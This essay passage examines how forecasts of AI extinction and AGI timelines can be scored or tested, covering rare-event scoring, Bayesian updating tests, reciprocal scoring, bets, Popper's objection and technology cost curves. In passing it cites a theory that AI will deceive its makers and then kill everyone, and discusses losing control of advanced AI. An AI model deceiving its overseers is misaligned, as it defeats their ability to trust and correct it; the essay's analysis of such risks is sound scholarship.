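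It would be much more efficient to use only questions where G says 1%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on judging forecasts of extreme events, explains that selecting cases by what a forecaster said beforehand doesn't bias the comparison, whereas looking only at the disasters that happened favours whoever always predicts disaster. About 1,100 such questions would be enough under the log score, and about 800 under the Brier score.

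Larger errors can be detected with fewer questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine one forecaster who says 1% and another who says one in a million. If both give those estimates for each of 300 independent events and none happens, the first gave that result a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the second almost 100%. The result is about 20 times as likely under the second forecaster's estimates. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say that systematic overestimates of rare risks can't be detected empirically.

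Critics are right that an ordinary average score can hide errors in forecasts of rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are effectively coin flips and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but has no skill on the coin flips gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing special about the rare events but is moderately good on the coin flips gets about 0.1, and lower scores are better. Measuring skill at forecasting rare events therefore requires scoring those events separately.

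Some fields have enough cases to do this. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates comparisons with 2,000 to 20,000 bins, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake. It recommends checking, before looking at observations, whether the expected amount of data could tell the forecasts apart. Forecasts of AI extinction would fail this check, since at most one such event can ever happen. Forecasters could practise on hundreds of bank failures and dam collapses instead, but a sceptic would still ask why skill at predicting those should carry over to superintelligence.

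Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring also pushes estimates up. The log score sets no limit on the penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has a reason to report something near the top of it. They add in a footnote that a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean of her range, though the median might be closer to what we think of as her belief. For example, if she is unsure which of several models is right, and they put the risk anywhere from one in a million to 10%, with every factor of ten equally likely, her median is about 0.03% and her mean is about 0.9%, nearly thirty times higher.

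The mean is the right number for a decision based on expected losses. A one-in-ten chance that a model giving 10% is correct adds one percentage point to the risk by itself. Reporting 0.9% therefore does not exaggerate the risk, though readers should know that nearly all of it comes from the models with the highest estimates.

Estimates of small probabilities also appear to depend heavily on how someone asks for them. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey of college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the Institute first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million,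 lower by a factor of 600,000.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought that the question format would affect experts and superforecasters less. That is plausible, but the effect could be much smaller than a factor of 600,000 and still matter. Researchers can test this now. If the same experts gave 3% in one format and 1 in 10,000 in another, we would know that their numbers were poor reports even of their own beliefs.

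### Comparing forecasters on milestones

A forecaster who can't be tested on extinction may have made other forecasts that can be tested. Suppose one forecaster gives three AI milestones probabilities of 5%, 20% and 10%, another gives them 30%, 50% and 40%, and all three happen. If the milestones are independent, the first forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.001, and the second gave it 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.06. The evidence therefore favours the second by 60 to 1. This is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, applied to forecasters, and its logarithm is the difference between their total log scores.

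A ratio of 60 to 1 is large for three questions, but it only compares these two forecasters. A third forecaster who had said 90% each time would beat the second by about 12 to 1, but might say 90% about everything. A fair test therefore needs to include some milestones that don't happen. If the first two forecasters gave the same probabilities to three more milestones and none happened, those results would favour the first by about 3 to 1, and the second's lead would fall from 60 to 1 to about 18 to 1.

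The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports real figures of this kind from the 2022 tournament. Four questions asked how soon AI would reach certain scores on three benchmarks and win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts assigned the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%, while superforecasters assigned them 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. Multiplying each group's probabilities together gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

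The multiplication assumes that the four results are independent, and they plainly aren't. Faster progress in language models probably raised the chance of all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 and 4 to 1, depending on which question we use. The true ratio is somewhere between that and 65 to 1. To find it, we would need to know how likely each group thought it was that all four results would occur together, which forecasters seldom report.

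This method still works well for forecasts of dates. If someone's view of AI led her to expect slow progress on mathematics and progress turns out to be fast, her forecast of when AGI will arrive should lose credibility, since the same view presumably produced both. The connection to forecasts of extinction is much weaker, because two people can agree on how capable AI will be in 2030 and disagree completely about whether anyone will be able to control it.

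*unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops this into an objection from within Bayesian reasoning. It compares the theory that AI will deceive its makers and then kill everyone with the theory that institutions will keep it safe. If both predict everything we have seen so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and Bayes' rule leaves everyone's prior odds unchanged. More years of the same kind of data wouldn't help. People who hold the two theories may even move further apart. When a new model finds many security flaws in software, for example, one side may take it as a warning and the other as reassurance.

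A critic replied with the example of aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor, but who can use physics to work out what will happen when they see one the size of the Moon approaching. The critic thought that ordinary facts about algorithms, economics and politics should likewise inform forecasts of AI doom. The post's author answered that the aliens know how meteors work, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism itself.

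The author is right that data can't settle a dispute between theories that predict the same data. But whether two theories predict the same data is a factual question, and the answer can change. If one side expects a training method to remove deception and the other expects it to teach models to hide it, a laboratory result could favour one of them. Both sides would have to commit to probabilities beforehand, and the author also recommends agreeing on precursors in this way.

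The evidence so far suggests that people with rival views about doom haven't differed much in their near-term predictions. The tournament's report, as quoted by a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, describes surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. The Institute later compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy on those questions therefore gave almost no basis for choosing between a high P(doom) and a low one.

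### Testing how people change their minds

The way forecasters revise their estimates can also be tested. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require judging what any piece of news should mean. They measure a person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives to "yes". This is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

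To see why, let p be today's credence and q tomorrow's. A Bayesian's expected value of q is p, since otherwise she should already have changed her credence. Her expected squared movement is then the average of q², minus p². Her expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p), minus the average of q(1 − q). Because q averages p, this also equals the average of q², minus p².

In their example, a person watches two fair coins tossed one after the other and estimates the probability that both land heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case has a probability of one half, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

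Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to AGI by 2035. Over two years of AI news, she moves to 40%, back to 20%, up to 40% and back to 20%. Each change adds 0.04 to her total movement, which comes to 0.16. She has already moved as much as she should have expected to move by the time the question resolved, but her uncertainty is still 0.16, as it was at the start. This suggests she has been overreacting, though an unusual run of news could also explain it.

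One person's record is rarely enough to show whether they depart from Bayesian updating. For someone who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above 2.69 would justify rejecting Bayesian updating with 95% confidence, and they think the real cut-off is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 points each. Too little movement in a single record can never justify rejection. They therefore recommend pooling many forecasts. When they pooled forecasts from over three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the forecasters moved about 20% too much on average, and that those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others.

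A forecaster can pass the test and still update badly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Overreaction adds movement and underreaction reduces it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Someone forecasting AI could overreact to each week's announcements and respond too slowly to a real breakthrough, yet show about the right amount of movement overall.

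The test also needs probabilities for a fixed event, but many AI forecasters publish a median date instead. Augenblick and Rabin show that if we see only how someone's expected value for a quantity changes, any sequence of changes could be rational, however erratic, because we don't know how far she thought the quantity might range. A median date doesn't tell us this either. Forecasters who want people to be able to check their revisions should keep publishing the probability of AGI by the same year.

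For extinction, the test can identify someone whose P(doom) jumps up and down without settling. It can't show whether 10% was a sensible place to start, and someone who never revises her figure passes easily while the question stays open. The results would also be skewed because only survivors could run the test. If two heads in the coin example meant extinction, survivors would see only the other three sequences, whose average movement is 7/48, compared with 9/48 for all four. A perfect Bayesian would therefore appear to survivors to have moved too little.

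Joe Carlsmith, who has written about AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies the same principle to people who become more worried each time a better model appears. A Bayesian can often predict the direction of her next revision. Carlsmith imagines someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. She will probably see no sign, and her risk will then rise to 10%. Her expectation is rational because the 20% chance that her risk drops to zero balances the 80% chance that it rises slightly.

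A forecaster can't expect a large rise in her own credence. Carlsmith's rule is that she should give at most a 1 in x chance to her credence ever growing x-fold. Someone at 1% should give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%, since a higher chance would already put her above 1%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million. A person with that credence should give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that takes her above 0.2%. If she can easily imagine a future AI system that would frighten her into saying 1%, her present estimate is too low.

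Carlsmith found an inconsistency in his own published estimates, which gave a 5% probability of AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% if such systems arrived, but he realised he expected to be much more scared than that. A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. This applies equally to pessimists, so someone at 99.99% should be more than 99% sure that she will never fall to 99%.

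This does test a person's P(doom), and she can fail the test well before any catastrophe happens. But it compares her estimate with her own later estimate, which may also be wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying who knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise once she is on the plane, and who is right not to raise it in advance.

### Predicting other forecasters

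When there will be no outcome to score forecasts against, organisers can score forecasters against one another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method of the same name, in which organisers divide forecasters with strong records into separate teams and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she believes the other team is competent and trying hard, her best guess about their median is her best guess about the truth.

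People can win a prize for agreeing without doing careful research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer, only the first option can win.

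To test reciprocal scoring, researchers asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to predict ten quantities that they could check at the end of the month, including COVID cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for accuracy under an ordinary Brier-type score, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third had no incentive. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with the ordinary score, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the ordinary score.

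This is good evidence that trying to match skilled forecasters makes people work about as hard as trying to match reality. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened. On a question about extinction in 2100, neither team would be rewarded based on the outcome.

The mathematical argument for the method has the same gap. It assumes that each person's research gives an estimate that is right on average, with errors independent of everyone else's. If all the forecasters instead overestimate a risk by the same amount, their distances from the median don't change, so the scores don't reveal the error.

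Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth about AI extinction, and they think forecasters may have an easier way to predict one another. For example, forecasters in a later tournament could start from the published medians of the 2022 tournament and adjust them slightly. The estimates might then converge without anyone having learned anything about the risk.

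In that tournament, the people best at predicting other participants' views also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have been better forecasters generally, or people with low estimates may have understood the group better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend such measures as a supplement to ordinary scoring, and argue that they would be worthwhile even if they improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. Organisers can later check the reciprocal scores for those forecasts against what happened, but for extinction the scores can show what careful people expect other careful people to think.

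### Bets

The Cosmos Institute complains that nobody loses money in a market for mispricing P(doom), and it praises researchers who bet early on scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers train them with more computation and data. Those bets could have failed, but an ordinary bet on doom can't work the same way because nobody could collect. Carlsmith uses a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs to show that inconsistent estimates can cost a person money, but he has to assume that the ticket would somehow pay out.

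A bet on human extinction can work if the person who fears it is paid first. A sceptic pays her $100 today, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. Ignoring interest, someone who gives extinction a 10% chance should be willing to repay up to $111, and someone who gives it a 1% chance should be willing to repay up to $101. The difference is equivalent to about one percentage point of interest a year, so an observer couldn't tell whether a person who agreed to repay $111 feared extinction or just wanted cash. At 95% the fair repayment is $2,000, which makes the bet better evidence of belief when someone is nearly certain of extinction. Even then, it is mostly evidence that she is sincere. Judging whether she was right would still rely on a single outcome, with all the limits described above.

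Bets about dates are easier, since both sides expect to be alive when the bet is settled, but they are hard to word well. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought that passing those exams would be little evidence of whether AI could replace workers. A question about replacing workers would be more useful, but the two sides would have much more to dispute when settling the bet.

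## The objection that an invention cannot be forecast without a roadmap

People can check a forecast of when AGI will arrive once the predicted date comes, so it avoids many of the difficulties with P(doom). But AGI may depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and some critics argue that nobody can say when a discovery will come without already knowing what it is.

### Popper and Deutsch

The philosopher Karl Popper used this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against Marx and others who claimed to have found the laws or trends that govern history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets it out in five steps: (1) the growth of knowledge strongly influences history; (2) no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow; (3) so nobody can predict the course of history; (4) so no theory of history can predict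 the course of societies as physics predicts the motion of planets; and (5) so historicism, Popper's name for the attempt to find such a theory, fails.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling births. Marx had a further problem, because capitalists could read his account of how capitalism would break down and change their practices to prevent it. People's responses to AI forecasts can also change the outcome. A government that believes a high P(doom) may take precautions that reduce the risk, and investors who believe a short timeline may provide funding that shortens it.

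The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper found the claim that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow" convincing, but admitted that it wasn't a logical proof and said he also had a formal one. *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz, 2004) defends the argument against some critics but concludes that the argument itself relies on a weak form of historicism.

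Popper accepted that economists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and objected only to grand predictions about whole epochs. The AI Futures Project's forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive is conditional in that it assumes no deliberate slowdown. But it also depends on what researchers discover before then, which an economist's forecast of the effects of a tax cut mostly doesn't.

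The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, distinguishes prediction from prophecy. In an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, he says that a legitimate prediction relies on a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. A prophecy claims to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. His example is someone in 1900 trying to predict how people would produce energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could produce energy, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. Even if she had somehow known about it, she might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because she wouldn't have foreseen the anti-nuclear movement.

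Deutsch takes the argument further in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He writes, in a passage quoted on the personal website noah's notes, that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will significantly affect that outcome. This would rule out timelines as well as firm dates. In the interview he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, but accepts astronomers' odds of an impact from the asteroid belt because they come from a good explanation.

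In 2025 and 2026, critics put a version of this argument to AI forecasters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about risks from AI. They said that predicting AGI requires knowing how to build it, and that nobody does. They criticized, among other things, a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo gave a 30–40% chance that the current approach to AI would peter out within a few years. If it did, he still thought there was a strong chance that researchers would find the missing breakthroughs within about a decade, perhaps in 2030, 2033 or 2035. The critics asked how anyone could know that the breakthroughs wouldn't come in 2070 or 2130.

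### Knowing when without knowing what

Popper was right that nobody can state the content of a discovery in advance, since stating it would be making it. But someone can forecast AGI by 2035 without knowing the method, because they are predicting only that someone will have found one by then.

Suppose a burglar is trying to open a safe with 10,000 possible combinations. She tries 100 a day in random order and never repeats one. She can't know the right combination until she finds it, but she knows she has a 50% chance of finding it within 50 days. A person can therefore have a well-founded probability for the date of a discovery without knowing what the discovery will be. So the logical version of the objection fails, and so does Deutsch's claim about probabilities if he means it to hold for every discovery.

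The burglar can do this because she knows how many combinations there are and that one of them works. Suppose instead that the safe is equally likely to have 10,000 combinations or a million. Her chance of opening it within 50 days falls to about 25%, nearly all of it from the possibility that there are only 10,000. If she hasn't opened it by then, the odds that there are only 10,000 fall from 1:1 to about 1:2. She can still calculate a probability, but it now depends on what she assumed about the safe. AI researchers are worse off, because they have no agreed list of the ideas they are missing or of the places to look.

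Kokotajlo answered that changes as large as the rise of language models seemed to come several times a decade, and that the industry now had enough money to search extensively for more. If they come three times a decade, the average wait for AGI is a little over three years if it needs one more, and about 33 years if it needs ten. Forecasting a date from this rate therefore also requires an estimate of how many breakthroughs remain, which a roadmap would supply.

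Deutsch's own examples suggest that he objects to forecasts without explanations more than to forecasts with dates. He praises *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which answered that it would not, for explaining why the Soviet system couldn't last. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the book's date was only roughly right. Such a collapse also depends on what people will come to know and believe. Walker also asks him about a line in his own book saying that people will achieve immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replies that if he wrote that people would solve the problem "within X years", this was prophecy and a mistake, but that he could properly say "I expect" it if he meant to describe his personal conjecture.

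A Bayesian might say that her credence is also a personal expectation, with a number attached. Deutsch wouldn't accept this, because he denies that theories have probabilities at all. But then anyone who agrees with him shouldn't call AGI soon very improbable either. Some of the forum's critics did, putting the chance far below 1%.

### Four inventions

Both sides cite history. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed as "moonshine" the idea of getting useful power from transforming atoms. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, though he didn't know which element would sustain one. The missing discovery, that neutrons can split uranium, came at the end of 1938, and a reactor in Chicago achieved a chain reaction in December 1942.

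Critics can cite Rutherford as the leading expert who failed to foresee a discovery less than a decade away. His mistake was to be confident that it wouldn't happen. Someone who had said in 1933 that there was a 10% chance of a working reactor within ten years would have seemed reckless, but would have made a much better forecast. AI forecasters today are in a position closer to Szilard's, since he had an idea of how a reactor might work but lacked one essential step.

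Wilbur Wright had more of a roadmap to flight than almost anyone, yet in 1901 he told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in December 1903, so his estimate was too long by a factor of about 25. He recalled the remark in a 1908 speech and said that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

Fusion power, by contrast, has taken longer than predicted. Physicists understood the reactions well enough to build a hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, and in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid. Understanding the physics had not enabled anyone to predict how long it would take to confine a hot enough gas for long enough at an acceptable cost.

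The Moon landing is the best case for roadmaps. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and two men landed in July 1969. Engineers could list the parts they needed, such as a larger rocket and a way for two spacecraft to meet in orbit, and they knew from physics that each was possible. But Kennedy's goal was a target with an enormous budget as well as a forecast. The Soviet Union also had engineers and plans for a landing, but it never landed anyone on the Moon.

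In Deutsch's example, nobody in 1900 estimated the probability of nuclear power, because nobody had thought of it. AGI is different because people have been trying to build it for decades, and human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, much as birds showed that flight was. A forecaster can at least ask how likely AGI is, though she may be unable to imagine most of the discoveries that will affect the answer.

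These cases show that experts can be far too pessimistic as well as far too optimistic, and that knowing the relevant physics is not enough to predict accurately when an invention will arrive. But they can't show how often forecasts without a roadmap fail. People remember Rutherford because he was proved wrong so soon, and few people quote the scientists who correctly dismissed an invention that never came. Measuring the failure rate would require collecting forecasts without regard to how they turned out.

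### Forecasting costs without a mechanism

Researchers have done something like this for the cost of existing technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas against cost and production records for 62 technologies, most of them chemicals, computer hardware or energy technologies. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. The formulas included the well-known Moore's law and Wright's law. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles.

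The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each formula only to data from before that year, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

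They measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and actual cost. The square root of this error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

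Production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a source of probabilities. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year pushes up every later cost. If someone estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the average squared error should grow in proportion to:

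τ + τ²/*m*

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from error in estimating the trend. With five yearly changes as data, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for twenty years ahead. The typical error in the logarithm of cost is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is about nine times as large for the longer forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The real squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. Years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to cluster, and once the model allowed for this, its predicted errors matched the real ones well.

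Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar panels from 33 years of data. Their model's middle estimate for 2030 was about 18% of the 2013 price, with a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper than in 2013. They didn't need to know which improvements engineers would make. They acknowledge that every technology has its own history and that trends sometimes break, but they found that these breaks were too small or too rare to ruin the forecasts.

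This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can give a probability to an outcome that depends on new knowledge. Solar panels became cheaper partly because people learned how to make them better, and nobody could have written down those lessons beforehand. Statistical methods can also compete with people who know the details. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. However, forecasts based on trends can also be wrong. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews a 2021 comparison of experts and statistical models on six energy technologies, in which both tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

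The test was also easier than a real forecast. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen. Nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, was one of them. They chose which technologies to drop by looking at each one's whole record, including years that a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen. Their results therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which those will be.

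### From a cheaper product to a new one

The database used by Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten years of cost and production data. Every technology in their test was therefore already in production when its record began. The test did not cover predictions of when a technology would first be built, and it left out machines that people tried and failed to build. The solar forecast gives a probability that panels will halve in price, but in 1930 the same method would have had no solar panel prices to extrapolate.

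A cost trend can help forecast when a new product will arrive if the forecaster knows how cheap its parts must become. Suppose the price of a component falls by 10% a year. If the product becomes practical when the component costs a tenth of today's price, it is about 22 years away. If the component must become a thousand times cheaper, the product is about 66 years away. A forecaster who doesn't know which threshold is right gains little from estimating the trend more precisely.

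For this reason, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* recommends watching how rapid improvement in parts such as computer chips makes new products economically feasible. It found that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had made poor forecasts of breakthrough technologies, perhaps because the magazine put too much emphasis on new science as the source of new products. The advice is good when engineers already know how to build the product and are waiting for cheaper parts. It would not have helped Szilard, who needed to learn that uranium could split and could not have used the price of laboratory equipment to predict when he would.

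AI has trends of both kinds. Computation is getting cheaper, and AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks. But the trend in task length has no known threshold, as the AI Futures Project has admitted. The dispute is over whether AGI mostly needs more of what researchers already have or still needs a discovery like fission. Forecasters who model computation or research speed are trying to answer this question, and their success depends on how well they can justify their thresholds.

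### Whether a roadmap exists in late 2026

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* records a debate over this question between two writers on AI risk, Tsvi and Abram. Abram put the probability of AI that rapidly improves itself without limit by 2029 at around 50%. Tsvi argued that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found few of them. He thought the performance of existing AI systems was weak evidence that they had what such a mind needs, because they did poorly on truly novel tasks and needed far more data than people do.

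Another participant, Mateusz, compared the debate to whack-a-mole, because Abram could suggest a way around each shortcoming Tsvi named, but there would probably be others that nobody had yet described. Mateusz in effect demanded a roadmap when he concluded that anyone who expects superintelligence soon needs a systematic understanding of intelligence that deals with all the obstacles in advance.

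Abram replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again, so they don't need a complete plan. They had already changed methods twice in a few years, first by training language models on human feedback and then by training them to reason through problems with checkable answers. He also argued that people need only make AI good enough at research to find whatever ideas are still missing.

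The first part of this reply explains how engineers can build something without a roadmap, as they often have. But it gives no estimate of how many attempts they will need, and forecasting the date requires one. Abram said that his own median date for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Tsvi and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo.

Some of Tsvi's evidence is now much weaker. In 2025, Abram agreed with him that language models usually made basic logical errors when asked to prove new theorems. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs are hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems can only rearrange what people have already worked out. They don't show that AI systems can do everything a researcher does, since a computer can check a proof but not whether a research project is worth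 pursuing.

The other change is that AI systems now do part of AI research. Forecasters can therefore describe a route to AGI in which AI takes over programming, then running experiments, then choosing which experiments to run, and finds whatever else AGI requires. Companies have partly automated the first two steps. The roadmap objection is now much weaker against forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher than it was against forecasts of AGI in 2015, because such a researcher would be an improvement on systems that people already use for that work.

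But a roadmap should also explain why each step will work. The main reason to expect AI to become good at choosing research directions is that it has become good at many other things, which is an extrapolation. The last step is to let AI discover the remaining steps, and Popper's argument applies to AI as much as to human scientists. Nobody can say what AI will discover, or how much is left to discover.

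Even if AI speeds up research, the time to an invention still depends on how much work remains. If AI speeds progress up by a factor of 1.7, as the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic, three years of research at the old pace would take less than two. Twenty years' worth would take about 12, and a century's worth about 59. The speed-up might itself grow as AI improves and shorten all of these times, but the forecaster would have to estimate that growth too.

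The objection is harder to answer when the forecast is of catastrophe. Whether people lose control of advanced AI depends partly on control methods that nobody has invented, and on political decisions that people will make after seeing systems that don't exist yet. Such a forecast has no counterpart to the steps from programming to research. Deutsch thinks new knowledge will save civilisation, and that past civilisations died for lack of it. A pessimist could answer that none of those civilisations was building machines more capable than its own people. Neither can say what researchers will have learned about controlling AI by the time they need it, and a P(doom) has to include a guess about that.

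## The view that ranges and scenarios should replace single numbers

A person who doubts every published P(doom) still has to decide what to do about AI. Some philosophers and planners think she can decide well without settling on a single number, either by reasoning with a range of probabilities or by choosing policies that would work tolerably in very different futures.

### Sets of probabilities

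In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing in the evidence favours 54% over 18% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more computing power wouldn't change that. Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person always has a single number, but he quotes several philosophers who disagree, including James Joyce, who calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

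Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* explains Joyce's view with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds 50 black marbles and 50 white ones, so the probability of drawing black is 50%. The second holds black and white marbles in an unknown proportion, and the third holds marbles of unknown colours. Joyce thinks anyone who gives a single number for the second or third urn is acting as if she had evidence that she lacks. Someone who treats every possibility equally will give black a 50% chance in the third urn if she lists the possibilities as "black" and "not black", but 1 in 11 if she lists the eleven basic colour words in English. Scott Alexander's suggestion that someone who knew nothing about AI risk should say 50% has the same weakness. If she listed ten possible outcomes and only one was a catastrophe, she would say 10%.

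An imprecise probability replaces the single number with a set. Let *P* be a set of probability functions, each of which gives every claim a number from 0 to 1 and obeys the usual axioms. The person's credence in a claim X is then the set of all the numbers that these functions give it:

*P*(X) = {*p*(X) : *p* ∈ *P*}

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set of probability functions that represents a person's beliefs to a committee. Each member has complete and coherent credences and updates them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The person is definitely more confident in one claim than in another only if every member is.

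The set contains more information than the ranges do. Suppose its members assign probabilities from 10% to 60% to AGI by 2035, and from 20% to 80% to AGI by 2045. Every member gives the later date at least as high a probability, because AGI by 2035 would also be AGI by 2045. The ranges alone don't show this, because they overlap.

Suppose the members' probabilities of a disaster run from 1% to 20%. As before, the disaster would cause a loss of 20, so a precaution that costs 1 is worth taking if the probability is above 5%. The member with the lowest probability expects a loss of 0.2 without the precaution and rejects it, while the member with the highest expects a loss of 4 and wants it. The range therefore doesn't settle whether to take this precaution. But every member would accept a precaution that costs 0.1 and reject one that costs 5. The members disagree only about precautions that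 cost between 0.2 and 4.

Evidence can end the disagreement. The members might learn something that is at least 5.2 times as likely when the disaster is coming as when it isn't. The lowest estimate among them would then rise from 1% to 5% or more, and nobody would object to the precaution that costs 1.

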